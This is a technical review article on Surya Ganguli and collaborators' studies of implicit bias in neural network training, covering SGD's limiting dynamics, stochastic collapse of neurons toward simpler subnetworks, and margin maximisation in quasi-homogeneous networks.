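# Surya Ganguli's work on the implicit biases of neural network training: stochastic collapse and rich feature learning

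## Implicit bias, gradient noise and why trained networks keep moving

Implicit bias is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from any term in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Interest in it grew because neural networks generalise even when they could simply memorise. A modern network has enough weights to memorise a training set with random labels, which have no pattern to learn. The same network trained on real labels usually does well on new examples, although nothing in the loss rules out a solution that only memorises. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, describe the hypothesis this prompted, that some process within training leads the network to a solution that generalises, when one exists, rather than to one of the many more that fit only the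 training data.

Surya Ganguli, a theoretical physicist and neuroscientist at Stanford University, has worked on this question with Daniel Kunin and others in four studies published between 2021 and 2024. Kunin is first or joint first author of all four, and Ganguli was mainly an adviser. According to the contribution statement in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021), Kunin developed the theory, Javier Sagastuy-Brena ran the experiments, and Ganguli was one of three advisers who also edited the text. For *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023), Feng Chen, Kunin and Atsushi Yamamura divided the theory and experiments, while Ganguli advised and funded the computing. Ganguli's co-authors were also responsible for the theory and experiments in *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024), according to its contribution statement.

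Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of B examples, and the learning rate η sets the step's length. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Gradient flow is an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no gradient noise. Only the 2021 and 2023 studies concern gradient noise. The 2022 study examines which weights stay small after the network fits the data, and the 2024 study examines lazy and rich learning. Both analyse gradient flow, so gradient noise cannot cause the biases they find.

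The 2023 and 2024 studies build on symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input. For example, if a neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, doubling the weights that enter it and halving the weights that leave it does not change the output.

### Strong patterns first

An older result shows how gradient flow can favour some solutions even in a very simple network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by a second. A single matrix could compute anything this network can, but the network's learning equations are nonlinear because the loss depends on products of weights.

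They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and split the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns by a singular value decomposition. Each pattern pairs one direction among the inputs with one direction among the outputs, and has a strength s* in the data. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each pattern develops without disturbing the others. Write a and b for the size of its weights in the first and second layer. In suitable units of time, gradient flow on the squared error gives

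da/dt = b(s* − ab), db/dt = a(s* − ab).

The product s = ab is the strength of the pattern in the map that the network has learned so far. When a and b start equal, the two equations combine into one:

ds/dt = 2s(s* − s).

Growth is slow while s is close to zero, speeds up as s rises, and stops when s reaches s*. The learning curve is S-shaped, with a long plateau and then a fast climb. Learning time is proportional to 1/s*, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns a pattern ten times stronger in roughly a tenth of the time. The rescaling symmetry between the layers keeps a² − b² at its starting value throughout training.

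Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations on 32 input patterns whose features came from a branching process. It was reasonably accurate for linear networks with small random starting weights, even though such weights do not satisfy the alignment assumption. Networks with a nonlinear (tanh) activation behaved similarly on this task, though the researchers expected that to depend on the problem. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the same process in deeper linear networks, which learn the data's patterns one mode at a time. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) cites later evidence that depth favours low-rank maps, which are made of few patterns.

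The equation determines the order in which the network learns patterns. It does not by itself exclude any pattern, because every s with a positive s* eventually reaches s*. A network trained this way is simpler than its data only if training stops early or if the hidden layer has too few neurons to represent all the patterns and so learns only the strongest.

### Networks that do not stop

Gradient flow comes to rest at a minimum of the loss, but real networks do not. Kunin and colleagues took five standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs, or passes through the data, with the settings used at the end of the original training. Performance had levelled off, but the weights kept moving, and the squared length of each step stayed nearly constant. Earlier studies had reported this constant speed for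 weights directly before a normalization layer, which rescales the signals passing through it. Kunin and colleagues found it for all the weights taken together, and also in a network without such layers.

Meanwhile, the weights drifted further from where they had started. The squared distance grew roughly as k^c, where k is the number of steps. An ordinary random walk has c = 1, and any other value counts as anomalous diffusion. However, the fitted c for ResNet-18 was not constant. It rose as the researchers included more of the trajectory, quickly at first and then more slowly. They suggest that the growth may be a sum of several power laws.

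To explain the motion they needed a model of SGD that includes its noise. The usual choice is a stochastic differential equation, which has the form

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW.

In each short interval dt, the weights θ drift down the slope of the loss L and receive a random Gaussian kick. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise for a single example, and it determines how large the kicks are in each direction. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, and a larger learning rate magnifies it. Chen and colleagues use this equation in the collapse study. They note that it matches the mean and variance of SGD's steps but is not the limit of SGD as the step size goes to zero, because the noise disappears in that limit.

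### A particle with mass and friction

The 2021 model adds two things that this equation leaves out, the finite length of the steps and momentum. With momentum, each update keeps a fraction m of the previous velocity v. Including weight decay, a weak pull of strength λ towards zero, the rule for step k is

v(k+1) = m v(k) − g − λθ(k), θ(k+1) = θ(k) + ηv(k+1),

where g is the gradient. Eliminating v leaves an equation in three successive positions, with one difference that looks forward in time and another, multiplied by m, that looks backward. For a smooth path the forward difference equals the velocity plus η/2 times the acceleration, and the backward difference equals the velocity minus η/2 times the acceleration. Put together, and with the noise added, they give

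(η/2)(1 + m) θ″ + (1 − m) θ′ + λθ = −g(θ) + √(η/B) Σ^½ ξ(t),

with ξ a randomly fluctuating force. Physicists know this as the underdamped Langevin equation, the law of motion of a particle that rolls in a landscape while friction slows it and random collisions jostle it. The mass is η(1 + m)/2 and the friction is 1 − m. So a finite learning rate gives the weights inertia, and momentum adds a little mass while removing most of the friction.

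For linear regression Kunin and colleagues solved this equation exactly. The loss there is a quadratic bowl. Its shape is in the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvectors are the bowl's axes and whose eigenvalues ρ are the curvatures along them. Along each axis the average motion is that of a damped spring, with damping ratio

ζ = (1 − m) / √(2η(1 + m)(ρ + λ)).

The weights overshoot the minimum and swing back if ζ is below 1, and approach it without oscillating if ζ is above 1. At the settings used in the ResNet runs, η = 0.0001 and m = 0.9, ζ equals 1 at a curvature of about 26. On a regression task built from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the predicted average path along the steepest axis matched the measured one almost perfectly at momentum values of 0.9 and 0.99.

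The noise never lets the springs come to rest. What settles down is the probability of finding the weights at a given place with a given velocity. To get simple formulas, the authors assume that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, Σ = σ²H, which makes the kicks strongest in the steepest directions. With negligible weight decay, the variance of the position along every axis is then

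ησ² / (2B(1 − m)).

The curvature cancels out because steeper directions pull the weights back harder but also have proportionally stronger gradient noise. The weights therefore wander as they would in a round bowl, however elongated the real one is. This round bowl is the part of the modified loss that depends on position.

The second part of the modified loss is proportional to vᵀH⁻¹v, where v is the velocity. Because this term divides by the curvature, it penalizes fast motion more along shallow axes than along steep ones. It is an implicit bias in the strict sense because the training objective does not include it. However, it governs how the weights move within one basin and doesn't explain why SGD ends up in one basin rather than another.

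The settled state also differs from an ordinary thermal equilibrium in that probability circulates in loops through phase space, where each point represents a position and a velocity, while the overall distribution stays the same. The weights should therefore oscillate along each axis of the bowl, faster where the curvature is larger.

### How well the predictions hold

To look for all three effects, Kunin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on ImageNet for five more epochs. They estimated the thirty axes along which its loss curves most sharply and followed the weights along the first and the thirtieth, whose curvatures differ by a factor of about six. The weights spread equally far along both axes, but their velocities differed, as expected from the velocity penalty. In phase space, the motion along each axis looked like a noisy clockwise rotation, and the two rotations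 had different main frequencies.

The frequencies are the informative part of that last result. Any rotation would be clockwise, because a positive velocity always increases the position. The result also rests on a small sample, two of the thirty steepest axes in a network with millions of weights.

The theory makes a numerical prediction for the constant speed too. Adding up the velocity variances over all axes gives an average squared step length of

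η²σ² tr(H) / (B(1 − m²)),

where tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. Doubling the batch size halves it, and doubling the learning rate quadruples it. For momentum, raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 1 − m² from 0.19 down to 0.0199, which multiplies the squared speed by about 9.5 and the speed itself by about 3.1.

Computing the product σ² tr(H) directly would take too much compute, so the researchers inferred it from one run and used that value to predict the others. They swept the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001, the batch size from 32 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0.8 to 0.99, with twenty values of each, and the predictions matched the measured speeds throughout. They read this as strong evidence that the network stayed in the same quadratic basin whatever the settings.

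I̶t is easy to read too much into the match, though.

The velocity is a sum of past gradients, with older ones weighted less. If independent noise dominates those gradients, the variance of the sum is tr(Σ)/(B(1 − m²)), regardless of the shape of the loss or the pattern of the noise. The speed test therefore shows that the total amount of noise stayed the same across the settings, but it does little to test the assumption that Σ = σ²H. The equal spread along two unequal axes is better evidence for that assumption.

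How far the network travels over many steps depends on whether successive steps point in similar directions. Raising the learning rate lowers the damping ratio ζ, so the velocity swings back and forth along more axes of the bowl, and later steps undo earlier ones. In the ResNet-18 sweep, the exponent c fell as the learning rate rose. The paper concludes that, counterintuitively, a larger learning rate slows the network's movement across weight space. This conclusion concerns only the exponent. Each step is longer at a larger learning rate, so the network can still cover more distance for a while, until the effect of the smaller exponent outweighs that of the longer steps.

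The theory accounts less well for the effect of batch size, since ζ does not depend on batch size but the measured exponent varied with it, and not monotonically. The model also cannot sustain a power law indefinitely. A particle in a bowl stays there, and a perfectly flat direction, where it could escape, receives no noise if Σ is proportional to H. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the distance eventually levels off, so it can explain the observed growth only over a limited stretch of training.

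### Doubts about the assumptions

Some critics reject stochastic differential equations as models of SGD altogether. Kunin and colleagues cite an objection from Sho Yaida that most such models let the time step shrink to zero but keep the learning rate finite, even though the two are the same quantity. They respond by including a mass term, which keeps the effect of finite steps in the equation alongside the noise.

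The 2021 paper offers less defence of its assumption that the noise is Gaussian. A sum of many independent contributions becomes Gaussian if each has finite variance. Simsekli and colleagues had argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, with occasional very large values. Li and colleagues had argued that batches are weakly dependent, since SGD normally runs through the whole training set before it reuses an example. The 2021 paper grants that SGD does not exactly meet the conditions, but assumes that it comes close enough when the dataset is large and the batches are small.

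The quadratic bowl is an approximation for any deep network, and the paper itself notes conflicting evidence: measured Hessians can have negative eigenvalues even at the end of training, which means that the loss still curves downward in some directions. Later work tested the approximation directly and found detectable errors. In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, Itin (2026) derived exact relations for SGD's discrete steps, with and without momentum, that require neither a quadratic loss nor Gaussian noise. In image networks with a smooth activation function, the curvature along the direction of travel fell from one step to the next, by an amount consistent with the gap between the measured values and the quadratic prediction. Itin also found that the sequence of weights has different statistics when run backwards, using a measure that would be zero if the curvature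 were constant.

The proportionality between the gradient noise and the Hessian H is proved in one case, linear regression. There, the gradient from a single example is its input multiplied by its prediction error. Near the solution, the only remaining error is the random error in the labels, which has variance σ². The covariance of the gradients is therefore σ² times the average outer product of each input with itself, which equals H. For deep networks, the paper calls the same proportionality a reasonable assumption and cites earlier work by Jastrzębski and colleagues.

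Kunin and colleagues also disagree with Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto, whose earlier analysis proposed a modified loss and circulating currents without giving explicit formulas for them. Chaudhari and Soatto claimed that SGD in deep networks converges to limit cycles, closed loops that the weights retrace. Kunin and colleagues reply that a loop closes only if the frequencies along the different axes are in simple ratios. Real data produce a wide range of unrelated curvatures, so the path should wind over a surface of constant modified loss without closing. This follows from their formulas, but the ResNet-18 plots cannot be used to test it, because each shows a single axis, and the motion along a single axis would rotate in either case.

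The last objection is that gradient noise can vary with the weights. Alnur Ali and colleagues considered a regression with one weight in which every target is zero. Each SGD step multiplies the weight by a random factor, so the noise shrinks with the weight, and for a small enough learning rate the weight converges to zero with certainty. A model with constant noise predicts that it jitters around zero for ever. Kunin and colleagues call the example a pathological edge case because its labels contain no error, so σ is zero and their equation also predicts a smooth decay. Their equation therefore handles this example, but their formulas still hold Σ fixed across the whole basin. Stochastic collapse, the pull of gradient noise towards simpler subnetworks, depends on noise that varies with position and vanishes as the weights approach certain regions.

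## How gradient noise pulls a network toward simpler subnetworks

Gradient noise vanishes in many regions of a neural network's weight space, and some of these regions correspond to smaller networks. Chen and colleagues study two kinds of invariant sets, which are regions that SGD can never leave once inside, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate.

In the first kind of invariant set, all the weights into a neuron, its bias (a constant added to its input) and all the weights out of it are zero. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero if the activation function passes through the origin, as most common ones do. The gradient for an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weights, which are also zero, so no training example can make the neuron active again. In the second kind, two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming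 weights, biases and outgoing weights. Every example gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical, and a single neuron with doubled outgoing weights could replace them. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 invariant sets of the first kind and 130,816 of the second, one for each pair.

Both kinds come from mirror symmetries. Swapping two neurons leaves the network's output unchanged, and the mirror is the set of points where the two neurons have equal weights. Because the loss on each example is the same on both sides, it has no slope across the mirror, so neither the gradient nor its noise can push the weights off it. For a vanishing neuron, the mirror operation flips the sign of all its weights. This is an exact symmetry only for odd activation functions such as tanh, but a smooth function that passes through the origin is close enough to odd near zero.

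Random starting weights never lie exactly in an invariant set, so these sets matter only if SGD approaches them.

### A cold hilltop

Take a loss with a single weight, L(θ) = (θ² − μ)²/4, which has two minima at ±√μ and a hilltop between them at 0. Suppose that the noise grows in proportion to θ, so that it vanishes on the hilltop:

dθ = (μθ − θ³) dt + ζθ dB,

where dB is a random Gaussian kick and ζ sets its strength. Without noise, the weight always rolls down into one of the minima. To see what noise does, take θ to be positive and follow its logarithm:

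d log θ = (μ − θ² − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dB.

The new term −ζ²/2 comes from Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes. The same effect appears with percentages, where a quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its starting value. Near the hilltop, θ² is negligible and the logarithm drifts at μ − ζ²/2. When ζ² exceeds 2μ, this drift is negative, and θ shrinks exponentially towards the hilltop without ever reaching it.

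In *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a lecture at the Brains, Minds and Machines summer course, Ganguli (2023) compared this landscape to a mountain that is very cold at the top and hot below. Heat shakes a particle around on the slopes, but if the shaking carries it to the top, it freezes there.

The long-run distribution changes in two stages as the noise grows. In a steady state the drift and the noise carry equal amounts of probability in opposite directions, so the density p satisfies

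(μθ − θ³) p = (ζ²/2) d(θ²p)/dθ.

Solving for θ²p and dividing by θ² gives

p(θ) ∝ |θ|^(2μ/ζ² − 2) exp(−θ²/ζ²).

When ζ² is below μ, the density has two peaks, at ±√(μ − ζ²), slightly uphill of the minima. When ζ² is between μ and 2μ, the density has a spike at zero, but the area under it is finite. Once ζ² reaches 2μ, that area is infinite and all the probability sits at zero. The potential Chen and colleagues give for this example has an extra factor of 2/ζ² in the exponent of θ. This is apparently a slip, because it would generally put the transition in the wrong place. The density in their appendix for a linear network agrees with the formula above.

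They simulated the process with μ = 1.5, for which collapse should begin at ζ = 1.73, using 10,000 trajectories at each of fifty noise levels. The share of trajectories that ended at the origin jumped near the predicted noise level.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth one-dimensional loss with an invariant set at zero. Write D(θ) for half the variance of the random kicks per unit of time, which is proportional to η/B. The set attracts the weight if

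L″(0) + D″(0)/2 > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. In the double well L″(0) is −μ and D″(0) is ζ². A larger learning rate or a smaller batch should therefore let noise hold the weight on a steeper hilltop.

### Collapse in many directions

A pair of real neurons has many weights that would have to become equal together. For this case Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition, which may fail even where the set does attract. For every direction n perpendicular to the invariant set, the noise along n must grow with distance from the set, and the second derivative along n of

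L − ½ tr D⊥ + (1 − δ) nᵀDn

must be positive for some small positive δ. Here D is a matrix, and D⊥ is its part perpendicular to the set. The last term is the noise straight towards or away from the set, which helps collapse as in one dimension. The trace adds up the noise in all perpendicular directions and counts against collapse, because a sideways kick increases the distance.

If the noise is equally strong in k perpendicular directions, it contributes (k − 2)ζ²/2 to the drift of the logarithm of the distance. This is −ζ²/2 for one direction and zero for two, and with more than two the noise pushes the weights away. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, conclude that equal noise can trap the weights by itself only if k is below 2. Two neurons with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights each, plus a bias, can differ in 201 directions, so their collapse needs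 help from the curvature of the loss, from weight decay or from noise that is much stronger in some directions than in others.

Uneven noise is common, and it can be enough. Consider a neuron with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, trained with random errors added to its labels. If the neuron is linear, the noise multiplies a + b by one random factor and a − b by another, so each of them shrinks as in the one-dimensional case. For a smooth activation function σ with positive slope at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that the neuron's weights collapse to zero if

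σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²,

where ζ² is the variance of the label errors and the right-hand side is the steepness of the best line through the origin and the data. Their simulations of 1,000 such neurons showed a sudden change at the predicted noise level. However, the weights started at around 0.001 and counted as collapsed below 0.01, so the simulations tested whether neurons stay near zero and not whether they come there from a distance.

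### Duplicate neurons in image classifiers

To look for collapse in practice, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with GELU, a smooth alternative, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry may create larger invariant sets that are harder to identify. They then grouped the neurons in each layer by their incoming weights and compared their outgoing weights in the same order. Several layers contained large blocks of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and nearly identical outgoing weights. The grouping ignored the outgoing weights, so it could not by itself have made them match.

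To measure collapse with a single number, they counted the independent neurons in each layer. They removed vanishing neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the layer's maximum norm, and treated two neurons as identical if the distance between them was below 10% of their norms. The second criterion may be looser than this, because the formula in the appendix uses squared distances with a cut-off of 0.1. Two neurons of equal norm could then be about 32% of their norm apart and still count as identical. Even so, the formula gives about 2 for unrelated neurons, far above the cut-off.

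In VGG-16, the collapse began between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels, which act as neurons, rises from 256 to 512. Earlier layers kept nearly all their neurons distinct. In ResNet-18, the fraction of independent neurons rose and fell from layer to layer. The researchers attribute this to its shortcut connections, which carry signals past some layers and allow two neurons to merge only if the neurons feeding their shortcuts also match.

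Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. This is weaker evidence for the effect of gradient noise than it appears, because all these runs used weight decay of 0.0005, which also removes unused weights and unneeded differences between neurons. Weight decay shrinks weights more per step at higher learning rates. Over 100,000 steps with momentum 0.9, it would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by a factor of about e⁵ at a learning rate of 0.01 and e⁵⁰ at 0.1.

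Changing the batch size is a cleaner test because it changes the noise but not the weight decay. The results matched the prediction less well: the number of independent neurons changed in complicated ways, and Chen and colleagues conjectured that the cause was the random alteration of training images or SGD's practice of drawing examples without replacement. A third experiment, with the learning rate fixed, supported the prediction more clearly, as assigning wrong labels to more of the examples led to more collapse. Wrong labels add noise, but they also weaken the signal that keeps neurons distinct.

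Training for a long time at a high learning rate is common and often improves the final network, even when the loss and accuracy stopped improving long before. This had lacked a good explanation. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Loss and accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. With each later drop, the network had fewer independent neurons just before the drop and higher final test accuracy.

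In the abstract of his workshop lecture *A strong implicit bias in SGD dynamics towards much simpler subnetworks*, Ganguli presented collapse as a mechanistic explanation of this benefit. He was more careful at the summer course, where he said that collapse "is correlated with the generalization improvement" and that he and his colleagues understood why only for deep linear networks.

### Patterns too weak to survive the noise

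The linear explanation starts from the two-layer network that Saxe and colleagues had solved without noise. That network eventually learns every pattern in its data. Chen and colleagues generated the data with a simple "teacher" network and added random errors to its answers. The data then contain a few strong patterns from the teacher and many weaker ones from the errors. A "student" network that learns them all overfits.

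With fresh label noise of variance ζ² at every step, the learned strength s of a pattern whose strength in the data is s* follows

d log s = (2s* − ηζ² − 2s) dt + 2√(ηζ²) dB.

This has the same form as the double well, with √s as the weight, s* in place of μ and ηζ² in place of ζ². The student never learns a pattern with s* below ηζ²/2. Stronger patterns settle at an average strength of s* − ηζ²/2. Weight decay of strength ηζ²/2 would have the same effect on the average, which is one reason gradient noise and weight decay are hard to tell apart in image networks.

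The same equation gives the effect of a learning-rate drop. Take a weak pattern with s* = 0.2, and let ηζ² = 1. While s is small, its logarithm drifts at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Lowering the learning rate tenfold changes the drift to 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. The student can now learn the pattern, but it first has to undo the collapse. After 50 units of time at the high rate, the logarithm has fallen by 30 on average, and recovery takes about 100 units. One unit of time takes 1/η steps, so each unit takes ten times as many steps at the lower rate, and recovery takes about twenty times as many steps as the collapse did. If training ends before then, the network effectively lacks the weak pattern but keeps the strong ones.

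The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights and label noise are aligned with the data's patterns. It also assumes that the two layers start with equal weights, but the noise makes this assumption almost unnecessary. Gradient flow keeps the difference a² − b² between the layers' squared weights fixed, while label noise shrinks it by a factor of e^(−ηζ²t), so the layers become balanced over time.

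Chen and colleagues checked the result with a teacher of eight patterns, 64 inputs and outputs, and 1,024 examples. Students trained with more noise had lower test error after the learning-rate drop. In this setting, noise from small batches had the same effect as noise from altered labels, as expected.

Forgetting weak patterns helps only if they are mostly error. Ganguli pointed out in his talk that the student cannot recover a teacher pattern below a certain strength from the training data, so losing it does no harm. But a learning rate that is too high would also erase somewhat stronger patterns that the student could recover. He also concluded more generally from the linear case that the network that generalises best sits at a saddle of the training loss, a point from which some directions still lead downhill. This might explain why measured Hessians still have a few negative eigenvalues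 at the end of training.

### Earlier proofs and discrete steps

In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), Ziyin, Li and colleagues proved that SGD can settle at a local maximum in the case of a single weight, and presented this as a way for SGD to fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work in their study of stochastic collapse. They link the finding to symmetry, extend it to many dimensions, and argue that this apparent failure can improve generalisation.

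The earlier proof has the advantage of working with SGD's actual steps. Near the hilltop, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. The weight converges to the hilltop if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. Suppose h is 1 for half of the batches and −1.5 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.25, so gradient flow leaves the hilltop. SGD also leaves it if η is below 1/3, is trapped between 1/3 and 4/3, and escapes again above 4/3. Under the continuous condition, trapping starts at η = 0.32, close to the exact 1/3, but has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues found such a limit in simulations of a two-neuron network, where a higher learning rate sped up the merging until a critical value, beyond which it stopped.

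*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at about the same time as the collapse study, extended the exact analysis to many dimensions. It also shows that the usual guarantees that SGD escapes saddles do not apply to saddles created by symmetry, because they assume noise that persists at the saddle, and here the noise vanishes along the escape directions. The paper measures stability by where typical runs go, since a few runs that move very far away can make the average distance grow while almost all the others converge. In a ReLU network, SGD took much longer to begin leaving such a saddle than one where noise persisted. The toy experiments in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* show a related effect at minima instead of saddles. SGD got stuck along a line of minima where the gradient vanished on every batch.

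Another objection is that good generalisation does not need gradient noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set at every step. On a fixed dataset enlarged tenfold with altered copies of the images, training without randomness reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD. Just training longer without noise gave 88.44%, and closing the gap required gradient clipping and an explicit regularizer. The result means that collapse is not necessary for generalisation, but it could still be one of several ways to keep a network simple, particularly as the noise-free runs needed a regularizer in its place.

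### Timing, Adam and the cost to later learning

The attraction conditions determine whether neurons merge but give little idea of when. Ramachandran and Sra model merging as percolation, the process in which isolated points join into growing clusters. They argue that neurons merge in distinct bursts, and that whole groups can merge at once in a network built from nested, interchangeable parts. In a toy experiment with 32 units, a tree-shaped network collapsed to a single cluster in 47% of runs. In a flat layer of the same units, clusters gained members one at a time, and merging stopped at two clusters.

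They also studied a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, as it learned modular arithmetic. Three bursts came at epochs 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000, just before a sudden improvement on unseen examples. Here they measured the effective rank of the weights, which can fall without any two neurons becoming identical. Ramachandran and Sra do not claim that the bursts alone caused the improvement.

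This Transformer used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer with its own form of weight decay. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the results for SGD do not automatically apply. Ramachandran and Sra derived a separate trapping condition and found that it held at 50 to 62% of the checkpoints they measured, which suggests that collapse under Adam is intermittent. They also found that weight decay helped drive the collapse.

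Merged neurons may make it harder for a network to learn new tasks later. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) links them to this decline in a trained network's ability to learn, called loss of plasticity. In its experiments, networks with cloned neurons were often in unstable states that certain kinds of noise, such as dropout, could help them leave. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so it may switch off one clone and not the other, whereas the noise from a batch affects both clones equally and cannot separate them.

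Neurons can also get stuck together when they are only nearly identical. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, analysed two ReLU neurons trained first on a task that aligns them and then on one that requires them to separate. A ReLU neuron is active for only some inputs, and two neurons at a small angle δ disagree on a fraction δ/π of them. Only these rare inputs push the neurons apart. On all other inputs, both neurons receive the same random update, and weight decay keeps shrinking the angle. Gradient flow averages over all inputs and recovers in a time proportional to the length of the first task. SGD may not draw an input on which the neurons disagree before the angle shrinks further. They prove that after long enough pretraining, SGD stays stuck, with high probability, for a time exponential in 1/η. The proof covers a set of starting weights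 with a probability of just over 1%, and for any fixed length of pretraining, SGD with small enough steps does recover.

Duplicate neurons are unlikely to explain every loss of plasticity. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) trained networks with Adam on a sequence of 40 tasks with random labels. They compared several proposed warning signs, including the rank of the Hessian, which falls when the loss curves in fewer directions. None was reliable, and one network with weight decay kept a high rank while its accuracy fell to about 10%.

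## Which weights are kept small after the training data are fitted

The 2022 study by Kunin and colleagues uses gradient flow, which has no gradient noise, and starts from the point where the network classifies every training example correctly. After that point, the weights keep growing, some faster than others.

### Why the weights keep growing

A linear classifier with weight vector w classifies an example with input x and label y (+1 or −1) correctly if the score y(w·x) is positive. The exponential loss is the sum of e^(−score) over all examples, and the commonly used cross-entropy loss behaves the same way for large scores. Once every score is positive, doubling w doubles all the scores and lowers the loss. No finite w minimises the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the length of w without limit.

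The direction of w, which alone determines the classifications, also changes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that w turns towards the direction that makes the lowest score as high as possible for a given length of w. Each example pulls on w with a strength of e^(−score), so the examples with the lowest scores pull hardest. If two examples score 1 and 2 when w has length 1, they score 10 and 20 when it has length 10, and the first then pulls e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as hard as the second. Eventually only the lowest-scoring examples have a significant effect on the direction of w.

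The lowest score is the margin, and this direction is the maximum-margin solution. Minimising ½‖w‖² while keeping every score at 1 or more gives the same direction. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the result to explain generalisation, since standard bounds imply that linear classifiers with a large margin do well on new examples.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network without biases is one example, with L equal to the number of layers. Dividing the margin by ‖θ‖^L gives a normalised margin that does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. The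 direction of the weights approaches KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) points of the maximum-margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, but it may be a saddle or a poor local minimum.

### Parameters that scale at different rates

Biases, shortcut connections and normalization layers usually make a network inhomogeneous. Kunin and colleagues therefore defined quasi-homogeneous networks, in which each parameter θᵢ has its own scaling rate λᵢ. The rates are nonnegative, and at least one is positive. Multiplying each θᵢ by e^(αλᵢ) must multiply the output by e^α, for any α and any input.

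A two-layer ReLU network with one hidden neuron is a simple example:

f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂.

For the output to grow 100-fold, the output bias b₂ must also grow 100-fold. The parameters w₁, b₁ and w₂ need to grow only tenfold, because w₂ multiplies a hidden value that grows tenfold with w₁ and b₁. So b₂ has rate 1, and the other three have rate ½. In ResNet-18, normalization cancels any change in the overall size of the earlier weights, so they can have rate 0, while the last layer's weights and biases have rate 1.

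The main theorem assumes gradient flow on the exponential loss. At some time the average loss over the n examples must fall below 1/n, which guarantees that the network classifies them all correctly. The parameters must also converge after a rescaling that removes their growth, each at its own rate. The limit, suitably scaled, is then a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½ Σ λᵢθᵢ² over the highest-rate parameters only, subject to yⱼf(xⱼ) ≥ 1 for every example j.

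All other parameters can take any size at no cost. In the two-layer network, the only parameter with a cost is b₂.

The reason is that the parameters grow at different rates. By the time the output of the two-layer network has grown 10,000-fold, b₂ has grown by the same factor but the other parameters only 100-fold, so nearly all the motion is in b₂. In a homogeneous network, the weights end up moving straight outward, the direction in which ½‖θ‖² rises fastest, which is why that norm appears in the maximum-margin problem. In a quasi-homogeneous network, the parameters with the highest growth rate increasingly dominate the direction of motion, and only their norm remains in the problem.

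Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, had found a similar effect by minimising the loss under a limit on the norm of the weights, without following gradient flow. Applied to the two-layer network, their argument compares the cost of each parameter. If certain values of the parameters give a margin of 1, scaling them up to a margin of γ requires a squared norm of

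γ²b₂² + γ(w₁² + b₁² + w₂²).

At a margin of 100, b₂² counts 100 times as much as any other squared parameter in the quantity being minimized. At large margins, this quantity is smallest when b₂ is as small as the data allow.

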